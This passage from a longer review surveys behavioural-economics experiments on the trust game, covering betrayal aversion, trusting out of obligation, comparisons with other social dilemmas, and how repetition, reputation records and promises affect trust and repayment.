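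Betrayal aversion costs pairs money. If 45% of trustees would split the $30, a typical investor would refuse to trust one, even though they would accept the same odds from a lottery. The pair would then end with $20 instead of $30.

### Trusting against the odds

Fetchenhauer and Dunning reached nearly the opposite conclusion in two studies from 2009. In the first, the investor could keep $5 or give it to the trustee. If the investor gave it, the $5 became $20, and the trustee could return $10 or keep everything. The second study used the same game with €7.50. Investors also estimated how likely trustees were to return money, and gave the lowest chance of winning they would accept to bet the same amount in a lottery. Dunning and colleagues report the results.

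| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that the trustee would repay | 45% | 59% |
| Chance required to bet in the lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Investors whose own figures justified trusting | 30% | 30% |
| Investors who trusted | 64% | 56% |
| Trustees who repaid | 79% | 90% |

About twice as many investors trusted as should have by their own figures (64% rather than 30%), which raised total wealth. In the $5 game, a pair has $5 if the investor keeps the money and $20 if the investor sends it. The average pair would therefore have $14.60 with 64% of investors trusting, compared with $9.50 with 30%.

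Ashraf et al. found something similar in the investment game. Of the 159 investors who sent money, only 36% expected a profit, while 26% expected to break even and 38% expected to lose money.

Asking people for odds is an indirect way to learn what they would do, so Fetchenhauer and Dunning later told investors the true odds. They first collected the decisions of 77 trustees at Cornell University and sorted most of them into two groups, one in which 80% had repaid and one in which 46% had. Each investor learned the chance that their own trustee had repaid, and also decided whether to bet $5 on a lottery with the same odds.

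| Chance of getting $10 | Trusted a person | Bet on the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 78% |
| 46% | 54% | 29% |

At 46% odds, the $5 investment brings back $4.60 on average, so even people indifferent to risk should have kept the money. Most refused the lottery but trusted the person. Fetchenhauer and Dunning conclude that the odds did not significantly influence trust. But the study had only 75 investors, so the drop in trust from 70% to 54% could be a real effect that it was too small to confirm. The odds clearly mattered much more for the lottery.

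These investors may have sent money because trust turned $5 into $20. In another experiment that Fetchenhauer and Dunning describe, 57% trusted a person, 25% took a plain coin flip, and 28% took a coin flip that also paid a second person what a trustee would have received. The payment to the second person made almost no difference. This does not fit easily with the passive-trustee games, where about two thirds of investors gave something away. One difference is that investors in those games could give a dollar or two, while in this experiment they had to stake everything.

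The contrast with Bohnet and Zeckhauser is harder to explain. Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that people who state the odds they require are deciding whether to enter a trust game at all, while investors in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's study already faced a particular person and had to say yes or no. When investors were told they would be assigned a trustee only if they handed over the money, the share who trusted fell from over 60% to about 35%. Trustees who were not trusted also got nothing in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's game but $10 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's, so refusing may have felt meaner. However, Dunning and colleagues report that giving the trustee an equal starting sum does not reduce trust.

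### Trusting out of obligation

Dunning and colleagues think people trust strangers because they feel they ought to. Keeping the $5 implies that the other person is a cheat, and people dislike insulting others like this, even anonymously. In one condition of an experiment, the trustee had to flip a coin instead of choosing. This slightly improved the investor's odds, but the outcome no longer depended on the trustee's character. In that condition 44% of investors sent the money, compared with 67% when the trustee chose. Investors also said that keeping the money was less rude when a coin would decide.

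This is good evidence because the experimenters changed one feature of the game and behaviour changed with it. Fear of betrayal would have had the opposite effect, making investors more willing to bet on a coin than on a person, since a coin cannot betray anyone. Investors might instead like giving a stranger the chance to behave well, which would be closer to a pleasure than a duty.

Investors' reports of their feelings suggest that duty is one reason they trust. In one set of studies, 41% of those who trusted said they did not want to or had mixed feelings about it, but only 18% said they should not or had mixed feelings about whether they should. No single measure explained much of the variation in behaviour. Feeling tense or guilty about withholding trust explained 13%, expected repayment 9%, pleasant feelings about giving 6% and tolerance for risk 0.3%. People are also not always good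 judges of their own reasons. When asked why they had handed over the money, participants most often answered that it was only $5, though they had turned down a lottery for the same $5.

Older children seem to trust more than younger ones, as one would expect if people learn the obligation. Dunning and colleagues cite an Austrian experiment in which children could give a bag of toys to another child, who then received four bags and could return two. About 70% of ten-year-olds trusted, compared with 27% of kindergarteners. When the other child could return nothing, 27% of ten-year-olds and 17% of kindergarteners gave up a bag.

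Politeness might also explain why so many investors send part of their money, which makes little sense as an investment. Fetchenhauer and Dunning note that the investment game lets players avoid the painful choice between trusting completely and not trusting at all. Sending $5 of $10 avoids insulting the trustee and carries half the risk of sending all $10, but also half the potential gain.

### Motives and beliefs together

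The table below shows how the pair's total wealth depends on the investor's motives and beliefs. Both players start with $10, the multiplier is 3, and the investor thinks trustees either equalise the two players' money or keep everything.

| What moves the investor | Expects 40% of trustees to equalise | Expects 60% to equalise |
|---|---|---|
| Making the pair's total as large as possible | $40 | $40 |
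| Own money only | $20 | $40 |
| Own money, and dislike of being behind (α = 0.5) | $20 | $20 |
| A felt duty to show some trust, met by sending half | $30 | $30 |

The trustee's real character does not affect these totals. Beliefs matter most for the investor who cares only about money, as the theory assumes investors do. For the other three investors in the table, a change in belief from 40% to 60% makes no difference.

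Many investors are too pessimistic. In the two studies from 2009, they expected 45% and 59% of trustees to repay, but 79% and 90% did. In *Trust as a personal resource*, Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues treat this as a general tendency to underestimate other people. Dunning and colleagues report that raising people's expectations makes them trust more and earn more. Discussion among investors can have the opposite effect, since people trust less when they decide in groups than when they decide alone, and so lose some of the gain.

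Not all investors are pessimistic, though. Those in Ashraf et al. predicted returns quite accurately, but the ones who considered sending everything expected about 150 units back and would have received only about 100. Correcting this overestimate would probably lower the pairs' wealth.

In *Heterogeneous Motives in the Trust Game*, Espín, Exadaktylos and Neyse (2016) had 774 residents of Granada, Spain, play both roles, which shows how often people who send money also return it. The investor could keep €10 or send it to the trustee, who would receive €40 and could keep it all or return €22.

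| | Would repay as trustee | Would keep everything as trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted as investor | 57% | 14% |
| Did not trust as investor | 14% | 15% |

Espín and colleagues suggest that people who trusted but would not repay were acting out of self-interest, counting on others to repay. Sending money was profitable on average, since 71% of the sample would have repaid and an investor would break even if only 45% did.

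The people who would have repaid but did not trust lost wealth even though they were not selfish trustees. They may have expected dishonesty, or feared it enough to refuse a bet with good odds. If two of them played each other, the pair would end with €10 instead of €40, although the trustee would have returned €22.

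## Experiments comparing the trust game with other dilemmas

Game theorists see the same conflict in the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, but players may not. Some experimenters have tested this by presenting the same payoffs as two different games. Others have had the same people play several games and compared their choices.

### The same payoffs in two forms

In two studies from 2025, Dunning and colleagues had students make two decisions in one session, ten to fifteen minutes apart. One was their binary trust game, with payoffs of (5, 5), (10, 10) and (0, 15). In the other, the student chose Up or Down at the same time as a partner chose Left or Right.

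| | Partner picks Left | Partner picks Right |
|---|---|---|
| Student picks Up | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| Student picks Down | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Picking Up is equivalent to trusting, and picking Left to honouring trust. The first study had 121 students and the second had 97. The order of the games made no consistent difference.

| | Trust game | Simultaneous game |
|---|---|---|
| First study: risked the $5 | 63% | 31% |
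| First study: expected chance that the partner would cooperate | 44% | 39% |
| Second study: risked the $5 | 56% | 36% |
| Second study: expected chance that the partner would cooperate | 49% | 34% |

The average expectation was below the break-even chance of 50% in both games.

Differences in expectations explain only part of the gap in behaviour. In the first study, expectations differed by 5 percentage points between the games and behaviour by 32. In the second, expectations differed by 15 points and behaviour by only 20. Dunning and colleagues also calculated how many students should have taken the risk, given their expectations and tolerance for risk. Far more students than that trusted, but the number who cooperated in the simultaneous game was not significantly higher than calculated.

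The form of the game therefore affected how much wealth the pairs could create. Risking the $5 adds $10 to the pair's total if the partner cooperates and $5 if the partner does not. A pair has $10 without trust, and if partners behaved alike in both games, the extra trust in the first study added between $1.60 and $3.20 per pair.

Dunning and colleagues had earlier asked people online which everyday situations the two sets of instructions brought to mind, then had about 100 others rate how well the common answers fitted. The simultaneous game reminded people of chess, poker and roulette, while the trust game reminded them more of helping a colleague, giving a birthday present or doing someone a favour. After the session, the experimenters told students that the two decisions were essentially the same, and many looked puzzled and leafed back through their questionnaires.

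In the trust game, the students felt more tense and guilty about keeping the money than about handing it over, which fits the view that people trust because they feel they ought to. In the simultaneous game and with a coin flip, they felt worse about risking the money than about keeping it.

The trust game may not be the only game that people treat differently from a gamble. Dunning and colleagues cite an experiment by Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez in which fear made people less willing to gamble alone but more willing to risk cooperating in a stag hunt. The investor's payoffs in the trust game are ranked in the same order as a stag hunter's, so people may treat both games as decisions about another person.

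### Why the second game was not a prisoner's dilemma

Dunning and colleagues call the simultaneous game a prisoner's dilemma, but acknowledge in a footnote that it does not meet the formal definition. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a student whose partner picks Left would earn more than $10 by picking Down, but here the student would earn only $5. Like the investor in the trust game, the student has a reason to fear the partner but no reason to exploit them.

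The simultaneous game is the same as the trust game except that the trustee chooses before knowing whether the investor has trusted. Self-interested players would pick Down and Right for the same reasons as in the trust game.

The studies therefore cannot show how people's behaviour in a trust game compares with their behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma. Students in a true prisoner's dilemma could also have profited from defecting, so they might have cooperated even less. The studies do show that people respond differently to the same incentives when the game looks different.

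The results do not show which difference mattered, because the two games differed in the order of moves, the labels and the layout. A trustee who knows that someone has taken a risk may feel obliged to repay, while a partner who chooses without knowing may not. Students could reasonably have expected less cooperation from such a partner.

Many experimenters ask trustees to state beforehand what they would return for each amount they might receive, and there is some evidence that choosing in advance makes little difference to what people do. Brokaw and Garcia (2018), in *Analyzing Behavior Across Four Simple Economic Games*, describe a review by Brandts and Charness of experiments that compared this method with ordinary play. Sixteen comparisons found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results.

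Dunning and colleagues mention experiments in which people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the Community Game than when it was called the Wall Street Game, but they add that results on such effects have been inconsistent.

### The same people in several games

If people treat two games as the same kind of problem, those who cooperate in one should tend to cooperate in the other. Researchers measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if choices in one game don't help predict choices in the other and 1 if they match perfectly. Suppose half of a group would trust in one game and half would cooperate in another. With a correlation of 0.2, 60% of those who trust would also cooperate, compared with 40% of those who do not trust. With a correlation of 0.5, the figures are 75% and 25%.

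*Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) had 576 people play one round each of the dictator game, the public goods game and both roles in the trust game, along with several games about punishing others. Peysakhovich and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying tendencies that could explain why some choices go together. The four cooperative decisions formed one group and the punishment decisions another. They concluded that people have a stable inclination to give something up to benefit others, which they called the cooperative phenotype. They also warned that the games are not interchangeable, because beliefs about other people influence choices in some games and not others.

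People who play several games in a row may repeat their earlier choices. Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013), in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, reduced this problem by leaving several months between games. The same people played two prisoner's dilemmas, a trust game in both roles, a dictator game and a faith game, and their behaviour was strongly consistent. This consistency may not extend to every pair of decisions, since Dunning and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people who trust more as investors are not more generous as dictators.

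Schroeder, Nettle and McElreath (2015), in *Interactions between personality and institutions in cooperative behaviour in humans*, also conclude that people behave fairly consistently across social dilemmas and the trust game, though they cite one study with contrary results. They also note conflicting findings on the dictator game. Peysakhovich and colleagues found that dictators' gifts correlated strongly with contributions to a public good, but Carlsson and colleagues found no strong correlation between gifts and cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

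### Matching investors and trustees to other players

A public goods game has one role and the trust game has two, so it is not obvious which decisions to compare. Investors send money without knowing what the trustee will do, much as group members usually contribute without knowing what the others will give. Trustees decide after learning what the investor sent, so they are most like group members who contribute after learning what the rest of the group has given.

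Brokaw and Garcia tested both matches in their undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. Forty-eight students played every role in four games, and the computer picked one game for payment. The trust game followed the original rules. In the public goods game, students played in groups of four, each student had $10, and the multiplier was 2. Students first stated an unconditional contribution, then how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others.

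Students who sent more as investors also made larger unconditional contributions. Students who returned a larger share as trustees when they had received more were also more likely to raise their conditional contributions when others gave more. Both relationships were significant at the 1% level.

Other relationships were negative. Students who sent more money tended to contribute less on average when they already knew what others had given. Brokaw and Garcia suggest that some investors send money to make a profit, and so keep their money when giving can no longer earn them a profit. This fits Espín and colleagues' finding that some people trust as investors but would keep everything as trustees. Students who returned a larger share as trustees made smaller unconditional contributions, which Brokaw and Garcia think may be a statistical artefact because several variables in their analysis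 overlap.

The positive results need confirmation. With 48 students and 27 regressions, some relationships would probably appear by chance. The students also played all the games in one session and in the same order, so they may have carried a rule of thumb from one game to the next.

Popov and Thielmann (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, ruled out carry-over between games by giving each person only one game. Their participants, about 2,500 people from a German online panel, had answered personality questionnaires weeks earlier. The computer assigned 452 of them to be investors, 444 to be trustees, 442 to play a public goods game, and the rest to play other games. Because Popov and Thielmann could not correlate the same person's choices across games, they tested whether the same traits predicted behaviour in different games.

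A general belief that other people are trustworthy predicted the amounts investors sent and contributions to the public good, which supports comparing the investor's role to the contributor's. However, the belief explained only 1.5% of the variation in amounts sent and 1.8% of the variation in contributions. Concern for other people's welfare explained 1.7% of the variation among investors but did not significantly predict contributions. A tendency to forgive instead of taking revenge explained only 0.4% of the variation among trustees.

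Most of these differences between games could be due to chance. Popov and Thielmann calculate that, with about 400 people in each game, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.17 between two correlations. They also note that correlations between personality and behaviour in such games rarely exceed 0.20.

On average, investors and contributors took similar risks in both experiments.

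| | Share of money sent by investors | Share of money contributed to the public good |
|---|---|---|
| Brokaw and Garcia | 50% | 51% |
| Popov and Thielmann | 55% | 52% |

Pairs and groups therefore both missed about half of the possible gain, but matching averages do not show that the same individuals were responsible. If half of a group sends everything in one game and half contributes everything in another, the gain in each game is the same whether or not the two halves are the same people.

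### What a correlation can show

McAuliffe and colleagues' experiment illustrates that correlations across games can arise without any shared incentives. They had 276 people, mostly University of Miami students, play six rounds each as dictator, investor and trustee, for a dollar or less a round. Repeating each decision let them remove much of the random noise from their estimates of the correlations.

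| Decisions compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sending as investor and returning as trustee | 0.47 |
| Sending as investor and giving as dictator | 0.54 |
| Returning as trustee and giving as dictator | 0.56 |

The dictator game is not a social dilemma, because the total payoff is fixed and the recipient makes no choice that could hurt the dictator. Yet people's choices as investors resembled their choices as dictators at least as closely as their choices as trustees. A correlation between the trust game and the public goods game is therefore weak evidence that players see the same dilemma in both. The correlation could also arise because some people are generous in any setting, or because players respond to features that all laboratory games share, such as unearned money and a partner they will never meet.

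McAuliffe and colleagues also found that a statistical model with a single cooperative tendency fitted the data badly. They needed a model with a separate but related tendency for each of the three decisions.

People can also behave differently in two games with the same incentives. In Dunning and colleagues' first study, the 32-point gap between two games with identical payoffs means that at least 32% of students trusted in one and refused in the other.

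To test whether behavior in the games reflects a trait that matters outside them, McAuliffe and colleagues collected ratings of the participants' altruism, trust and trustworthiness. The participants rated themselves, and 587 relatives, friends and other acquaintances rated them by email. The amount a person sent as an investor had almost no correlation with how trusting they considered themselves (0.10) or how trusting others considered them (0.03). Trustees' returns had a slightly stronger correlation (0.22) with other people's ratings of their trustworthiness.

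McAuliffe and colleagues then estimated what the three decisions had in common, using the trustee's decision as the anchor. This shared tendency correlated at about 0.2 with ratings of altruism and trust, and at 0.33 with other people's ratings of trustworthiness. A single game may therefore be a poor measure of a trait that several games together can partly measure.

When 200 participants came back at least a week later, what their decisions had in common was no longer significantly related to most of the ratings. People still behaved much as they had the first time, though they returned less as trustees and gave less as dictators. They sent as much as before. McAuliffe and colleagues suspect that people arrive with cooperative habits from daily life and then learn that selfishness in an anonymous laboratory does not harm their reputation.

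The change had little effect on the wealth that pairs created, because investors sent about half their money both times. The average share that trustees returned fell from 42% to 36%, so investors got back roughly $1.08 for each dollar sent instead of $1.26.

Researchers disagree about how large a correlation across games should be to count as evidence of a trait. According to McAuliffe and colleagues, Haesevoets, Folmer and Van Hiel (2015) found an average correlation of 0.22 among seven games, including the dictator game and the investor's role, and squared it to conclude that one game explains less than 5% of the variation in another. McAuliffe and colleagues object that if a single hidden trait influences both games equally, a correlation of 0.22 means that the trait explains 22% of the variation in each. They expect a broad trait to produce modest correlations, and think very high ones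 suggest that the games measure something narrower, such as how people behave in laboratory games.

We can learn little about how people respond to incentives from a trait that affects their behaviour across games. To test whether people recognise the same dilemma in two games, an experimenter would have to change the same incentive in both, such as the gain from exploiting a partner, and see whether behaviour changes in the same way.

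### Trust where both players are tempted

Researchers have studied how the size of the temptation to defect affects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) combined 212 results from studies conducted between 1960 and 2011 in 28 countries. Most of the studies used a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game. Trust here means either the expectation that one's partners will cooperate in the game or a lasting trait, measured by agreement with questionnaire statements such as "Most people are basically honest".

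People's expectation that others would cooperate correlated with their own cooperation at 0.58, while trust as a personality trait correlated with it at only 0.26. The correlation with expectations was about the same whether people played once or repeatedly. It was also similar whether researchers asked about expectations before people chose (0.58) or after (0.55), so it probably does not come from people justifying their choices afterwards. It could still partly reflect cooperative people assuming that others are like them.

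Balliet and Van Lange measured the conflict between the players with an index that Rapoport devised for the prisoner's dilemma:

index = (R − P) / (T − S)

The index runs from 0 to 1, and a lower value means more conflict. With payoffs of $15, $10, $5 and $0 for T, R, P and S, the index is 5/15, or about 0.33. A player gains $5 by defecting against a cooperator, and each player also gains $5 when both cooperate instead of both defecting. With payoffs of $12, $9, $3 and $0, the index is 0.5. The gain from defecting falls to $3, and the gain from mutual cooperation rises to $6.

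Expectations correlated with cooperation at 0.65 in studies with an index of 0.33 and at 0.45 in studies with an index of 0.5. The relationship with the index remained after Balliet and Van Lange controlled for other differences, including the year of publication and whether people played for real money. The results for trust as a trait were in the same direction, but only 25 studies reported enough information and the relationship was not significant.

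Greater conflict can therefore reduce cooperation in two ways. Earlier experiments that Balliet and Van Lange cite found that when the index is low, people expect less cooperation and their own choices depend more on what they expect.

Applying this to the trust game takes some care. Balliet and Van Lange left trust games out because the players have different roles and move in sequence, and because researchers usually describe the first player's choice as trust instead of cooperation. The link between expectations and behaviour also means something different there. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about their own money defects whatever they expect their partner to do, so if expectations influence choices, the players affected must care about something else, such as not letting down a cooperative partner. In the trust game, even a selfish investor has a reason to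 respond to expectations, because investing is profitable if the trustee repays enough.

Ashraf et al. found that investors respond to their expectations of repayment. A stronger temptation for the trustee affects a self-interested investor only by making repayment seem less likely. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a higher temptation payoff gives both players more to gain from defecting and more reason to expect the other to defect.

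## Experiments that add repetition, reputation, promises or penalties

In a one-shot game, a self-interested trustee has no reason to repay, but one who will meet the same investor again may lose by keeping the money. Experimenters have added repeated play, public records, messages and fines to the trust game to see what makes trustees repay.

### When repetition makes repayment worthwhile

Suppose that after each round there is a probability w of playing another. The investor trusts until the trustee first abuses that trust, and never trusts again afterwards. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. A trustee who always honours trust earns R2 in every round, for an expected total of

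R2 + wR2 + w²R2 + … = R2 / (1 − w)

A trustee who abuses trust straight away earns T2 once and P2 in every later round, for an expected total of

T2 + wP2 / (1 − w)

Honouring trust pays at least as well if R2 / (1 − w) ≥ T2 + wP2 / (1 − w), which simplifies to

w ≥ (T2 − R2) / (T2 − P2)

Raub and colleagues use the right-hand side as a measure of the trustee's temptation in a repeated game. In the tree from Dunning and colleagues, a trustee who abuses trust gains $5 now and loses $5 in every later round. If w, the probability of another round, is 1/2, there is one later round on average, so the expected loss equals the gain.

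| Game | T2 | R2 | P2 | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreps | 15 | 10 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Dunning and colleagues | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Krueger and colleagues | 500 | 250 | 100 | 5/8 |
| Investment game, $10 sent and $20 returned | 40 | 20 | 10 | 2/3 |
| Investment game, $10 sent and $11 returned | 40 | 29 | 10 | 11/30 |

The two investment-game rows differ only in how the players divide the $40 they have in each round. A self-interested trustee will keep returning $11 if the chance of another round is at least 37%, but will keep splitting the money equally only if that chance is at least 67%. An investor who accepts a small profit can therefore secure the pair's full gain in some cases where an investor who insists on equality cannot.

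Even when the condition holds, the players may not cooperate. Raub and colleagues point out that never trusting remains an equilibrium no matter how likely another round is, and that theorists usually just assume players will settle on the equilibrium that is better for both.

The trigger strategy is also very harsh. If the investor sometimes loses money through bad luck, refusing to trust again after one loss would end a profitable relationship, but never reacting would encourage the trustee to abuse the investor's trust. Withholding trust only temporarily can deter abuse at a lower cost.

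### A known last round

If both players know that the game has exactly eight rounds, a self-interested trustee would keep the money in round 8 because there are no later rounds to gain from repaying. The investor therefore does not trust in round 8, whatever happened before. Since repaying in round 7 can't change that, the trustee would keep the money in round 7 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With the payoffs in the tree, the pair earns $80 over the eight rounds instead of $160.

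This argument requires the investor to be certain that the trustee is self-interested. Suppose instead that 30% of trustees always repay, that the investor cannot tell which ones, and that there are two rounds.

- In round 2, self-interested trustees keep the money, so the investor trusts only if the trustee is at least 50% likely to be honest.
- In round 1, a self-interested trustee who keeps the money earns $15, then $5 when the investor refuses to trust again, for a total of $20. One who repays earns $10, and then $15 if the investor trusts again, for a total of $25.
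- If all self-interested trustees repaid in round 1, the investor would learn nothing from being repaid and would not trust in round 2. In equilibrium, only some of them repay. Out of 100 trustees, the 30 honest ones repay, and so do 30 of the 70 self-interested ones.
- An investor who has been repaid now thinks the trustee is 50% likely to be honest, and trusts again half the time. This makes self-interested trustees indifferent between repaying and keeping the money in round 1, since both earn $20 on average.

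The investor expects a 60% chance of repayment in round 1 and therefore trusts, although the same investor would keep the money in a one-shot game. The pair's expected total over the two rounds is $30.25 instead of $20.

With two rounds, the investor trusts in round 1 if at least a quarter of trustees are honest. Each extra round halves the share needed, so with eight rounds it is 1/256, or about 0.4%. A very small chance that the trustee is honest can therefore sustain trust for much of a long game, before it collapses near the end.

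Camerer and Weigelt tested this theory with their eight-round lending game, in which a few borrowers preferred to repay. After playing the game many times, participants behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but borrowers repaid more often and kept repaying until later in the game than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by assuming that lenders believed another 17% of borrowers preferred to repay. They called this belief "homemade" because the players brought it to the experiment. The belief is plausible, since many trustees repay even in one-shot games.

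Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results with the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour moved in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, and homemade beliefs could not explain this. The theory therefore describes the pattern of early repayment and late default better than how borrowers respond to incentives.

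### What investors learn from their partners

In Berg and colleagues' experiment, investors did not send less after reading that many earlier trustees had kept the money, but investors do adjust how much they send after experiencing a partner's behaviour themselves.

Duncan and colleagues combined 404 results from 68 studies in which 8,285 people played repeatedly with the same partners. They measured learning mainly as the change from the first round to the last in how much investors sent. The share of the multiplied money that the partner returned had by far the strongest influence, with a coefficient of 3.0. If that share was measured from 0 to 1, returning 10 percentage points more would increase the change by about 0.3 standard deviations.

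How much investors learned also depended on the information they received before the game about a partner's moral character, but not on whether the partner belonged to their own social group.

Many of the studies used computer programs as partners, so the results describe how investors respond to repayment, not whether repetition makes real trustees repay. Duncan and colleagues could calculate results for only 56% of the eligible articles, mostly because the others did not report the necessary data. The missing studies might have shown a different pattern.

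### Letting strangers see a trustee's record

The trustee does not need to meet the same investor again if future investors can find out what happened. Suppose each new investor checks the trustee's record with probability v, refuses to trust anyone who has cheated, and trusts everyone else without looking. The condition for repaying becomes

w × v ≥ (T2 − R2) / (T2 − P2)

With the payoffs in the tree, a self-interested trustee will repay if every investor checks and the chance of another round is at least 50%. If only 70% of investors check, the chance must be at least 71%.

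In *Trust and trustworthiness reputations in an investment game*, Charness, Du and Yang (2011) tested the effect of showing investors a record of their trustee's past choices. In Shanghai, 160 students played 36 rounds of a binary trust game in groups of ten, with a randomly chosen partner each round, and spent half the rounds as investor and half as trustee. Some investors had no information about their trustee. Others could look up how often the trustee had repaid, or how often the trustee had trusted others when playing as investor.

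| What investors could look up | Investors who trusted | Trustees who repaid when trusted | Rounds with trust and repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | 24% | 6% |
| Trustee's record of repaying | 54% | 66% | 36% |
| Trustee's record of trusting others | 54% | 28% | 15% |

A trustee who abuses trust does not change the pair's total in this game. Pairs made 24% of the possible gain without records and 54% with either kind of record. Average payments, which included 10 yuan for attending, rose from 37.80 to 48.35 yuan.

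Trustees were more honest only when investors could see their record of repaying. Investors trusted just as often when they instead saw how often the trustee had trusted others, although few of those trustees repaid. Charness and colleagues think these investors increasingly trusted to build a good record, so that others would trust them when they became trustees. Players who trusted more often earned more overall. A group with mostly selfish trustees can therefore still create a lot of wealth if its members have another reason to trust.

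Trusting did not pay directly in either case. Investors needed a repayment rate of 7/9, or 78%, to break even, but the rate was only 66% even when trustees had repayment records. Some investors could have avoided much of the loss by being more selective. Investors looked at the trustee's record about 70% of the time. Among those who looked, 13% trusted when the trustee had repaid no more than 40% of the time, and 95% trusted when the trustee had repaid more than 90% of the time.

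The players knew when the game would end, and cooperation declined towards the last round. In the final six rounds, 41% of trustees with a repayment record to protect repaid, compared with an average of 66% over the whole game. Among trustees whose records showed only how often they had trusted others, almost none repaid in those rounds.

Pairing people with the same partner repeatedly usually raises trust and repayment more than showing strangers a trustee's record. Charness and colleagues describe an experiment by Bohnet and Huck (2004) in which trustees repaid most often when they had a fixed partner, slightly less often when strangers could see their record, and much less often when strangers could not. In an online-market experiment by Bolton and colleagues (2004), buyers' feedback about sellers also raised trust and honesty, but keeping the same buyers and sellers together raised them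 more.

Information about trustees can matter even when players could in theory cooperate without it. Charness and colleagues report that Duffy and colleagues (2008) had groups of six play a trust game with changing partners and an 80% chance of another round. The payoffs allowed an equilibrium in which everyone trusted and repaid, because any abuse would cause trust to break down across the group. Players cooperated much more when investors could see the trustee's previous decision.

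### Promises and other messages

Messages do not change the payoffs, so a self-interested trustee should ignore even their own promise. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested this with students in California. If the investor did not trust, each player got $5. If the investor trusted, the trustee could take $14 and leave the investor with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die. If the trustee rolled, the investor got $12 unless the die came up 1, for an average of $10. An investor who got nothing could not tell whether the trustee had taken the $14 or rolled a 1.

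In some sessions, trustees could first write the investor a message, and in others investors could write to trustees. In two further sets of sessions, each player received $7 instead of $5 when the investor did not trust the trustee. All trustees chose whether to roll before learning what their investor had done. The last three columns below are calculated from the number of pairs reaching each outcome, counting a roll as $10 for the investor.

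| Payoff without trust, and who could write | Investors who trusted | Trustees who chose to roll | Investor's average | Trustee's average | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each, nobody | 56% | 44% | $4.22 | $9.20 | $13.42 |
| $5 each, trustee | 74% | 67% | $6.31 | $9.64 | $15.95 |
| $5 each, investor | 67% | 39% | $4.24 | $10.02 | $14.26 |
| $7 each, nobody | 23% | 25% | $6.23 | $8.27 | $14.50 |
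| $7 each, trustee | 47% | 49% | $6.78 | $9.06 | $15.84 |

When investors could get $5 by not trusting, letting trustees send messages raised the pair's total by about $2.50, and most of the extra money went to investors. Without messages, the average investor earned less than $5. Messages from investors had no significant effect on either player.

The sessions with $7 payoffs are a stricter test of promises, because trust raises the pair's total only if the trustee rolls. The pair has $14 if the investor does not trust and also $14 if the trustee takes everything. With messages from trustees, the investor trusted and the trustee rolled in 31% of pairs, up from 8% without messages. The average investor still ended slightly below $7.

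The trustees who wrote messages could say anything except who they were, and about half of them promised to roll or said they would. In the two sets of sessions combined, 79% of those trustees chose to roll, compared with 33% of trustees who made no such promise. Of the investors who received a promise, 79% trusted, compared with 37% of the others.

### Why people keep promises

Charness and Dufwenberg explain this with guilt aversion, the wish not to let down someone who expects better of you. Suppose the trustee thinks the investor sees a chance q of a roll. The investor then expects 10q dollars on average, and a trustee who takes the $14 feels guilty in proportion to that amount. With γ as the trustee's sensitivity to guilt, the trustee rolls if

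14 − γ × 10q < 10

which means that γ × q must be above 0.4. A trustee with γ = 0.6 takes the money if q is 50% but rolls if q is 75%. A promise that raises the investor's hopes can therefore change the trustee's own choice. In all five sets of sessions, trustees who rolled thought investors had expected it more than trustees who took the money did.

People may also dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, concludes that changes in expectations cannot explain the effect of promises, and that people prefer keeping promises for its own sake.

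Ismayilov used the game of Charness and Dufwenberg but did not deliver every message. When messages reached the investor, 59% of trustees who had made a promise were trustworthy, compared with 45% of those who had not. When messages were not delivered, the figures were 39% and 11%. Guilt about disappointing the investor does not explain the second gap, because an undelivered promise cannot raise the investor's expectations. But trustees who already planned to repay may have been more willing to promise, so the promises themselves may not have changed what trustees did.

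In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), trustees could send only a ready-made promise or nothing. These promises were much less effective than messages in people's own words.

### Talking before the investment game

In *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk*, Ben-Ner, Putterman and Ren let both players communicate before the investment game. Students at the University of Minnesota played ten rounds, each with a different anonymous partner. In some rounds, each player could propose an amount to send and a share to return, using numbers only. In others, the players first had a minute to chat by text. None of the proposals or agreements was binding.

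The table compares students who played five rounds without communication, then switched to numbers or chat for the next five. Both players started with 10 experimental dollars.

| | Average sent | Share of received money returned | Pair's average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication, rounds 1–5 | 7.34 | 42.5% | 34.68 |
| Numbers only, rounds 6–10 | 7.76 | 47.6% | 35.52 |
| Chat and numbers, rounds 6–10 | 9.85 | 59.2% | 39.70 |

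With chat, pairs made 98.5% of the possible gain. They had less room to improve than pairs in most experiments, because these students sent more than usual even without communication. Ben-Ner and colleagues suggest that an on-screen table showing the result of every choice may have helped.

Exchanging numbers without chat was less reliable. In the first five rounds, pairs who agreed on a numerical proposal earned more than pairs who could not communicate, but pairs who failed to agree earned less, because their investors became more cautious. Chat helped more pairs agree in these rounds, with 79% reaching an agreement, compared with 60% of pairs who could only exchange numbers.

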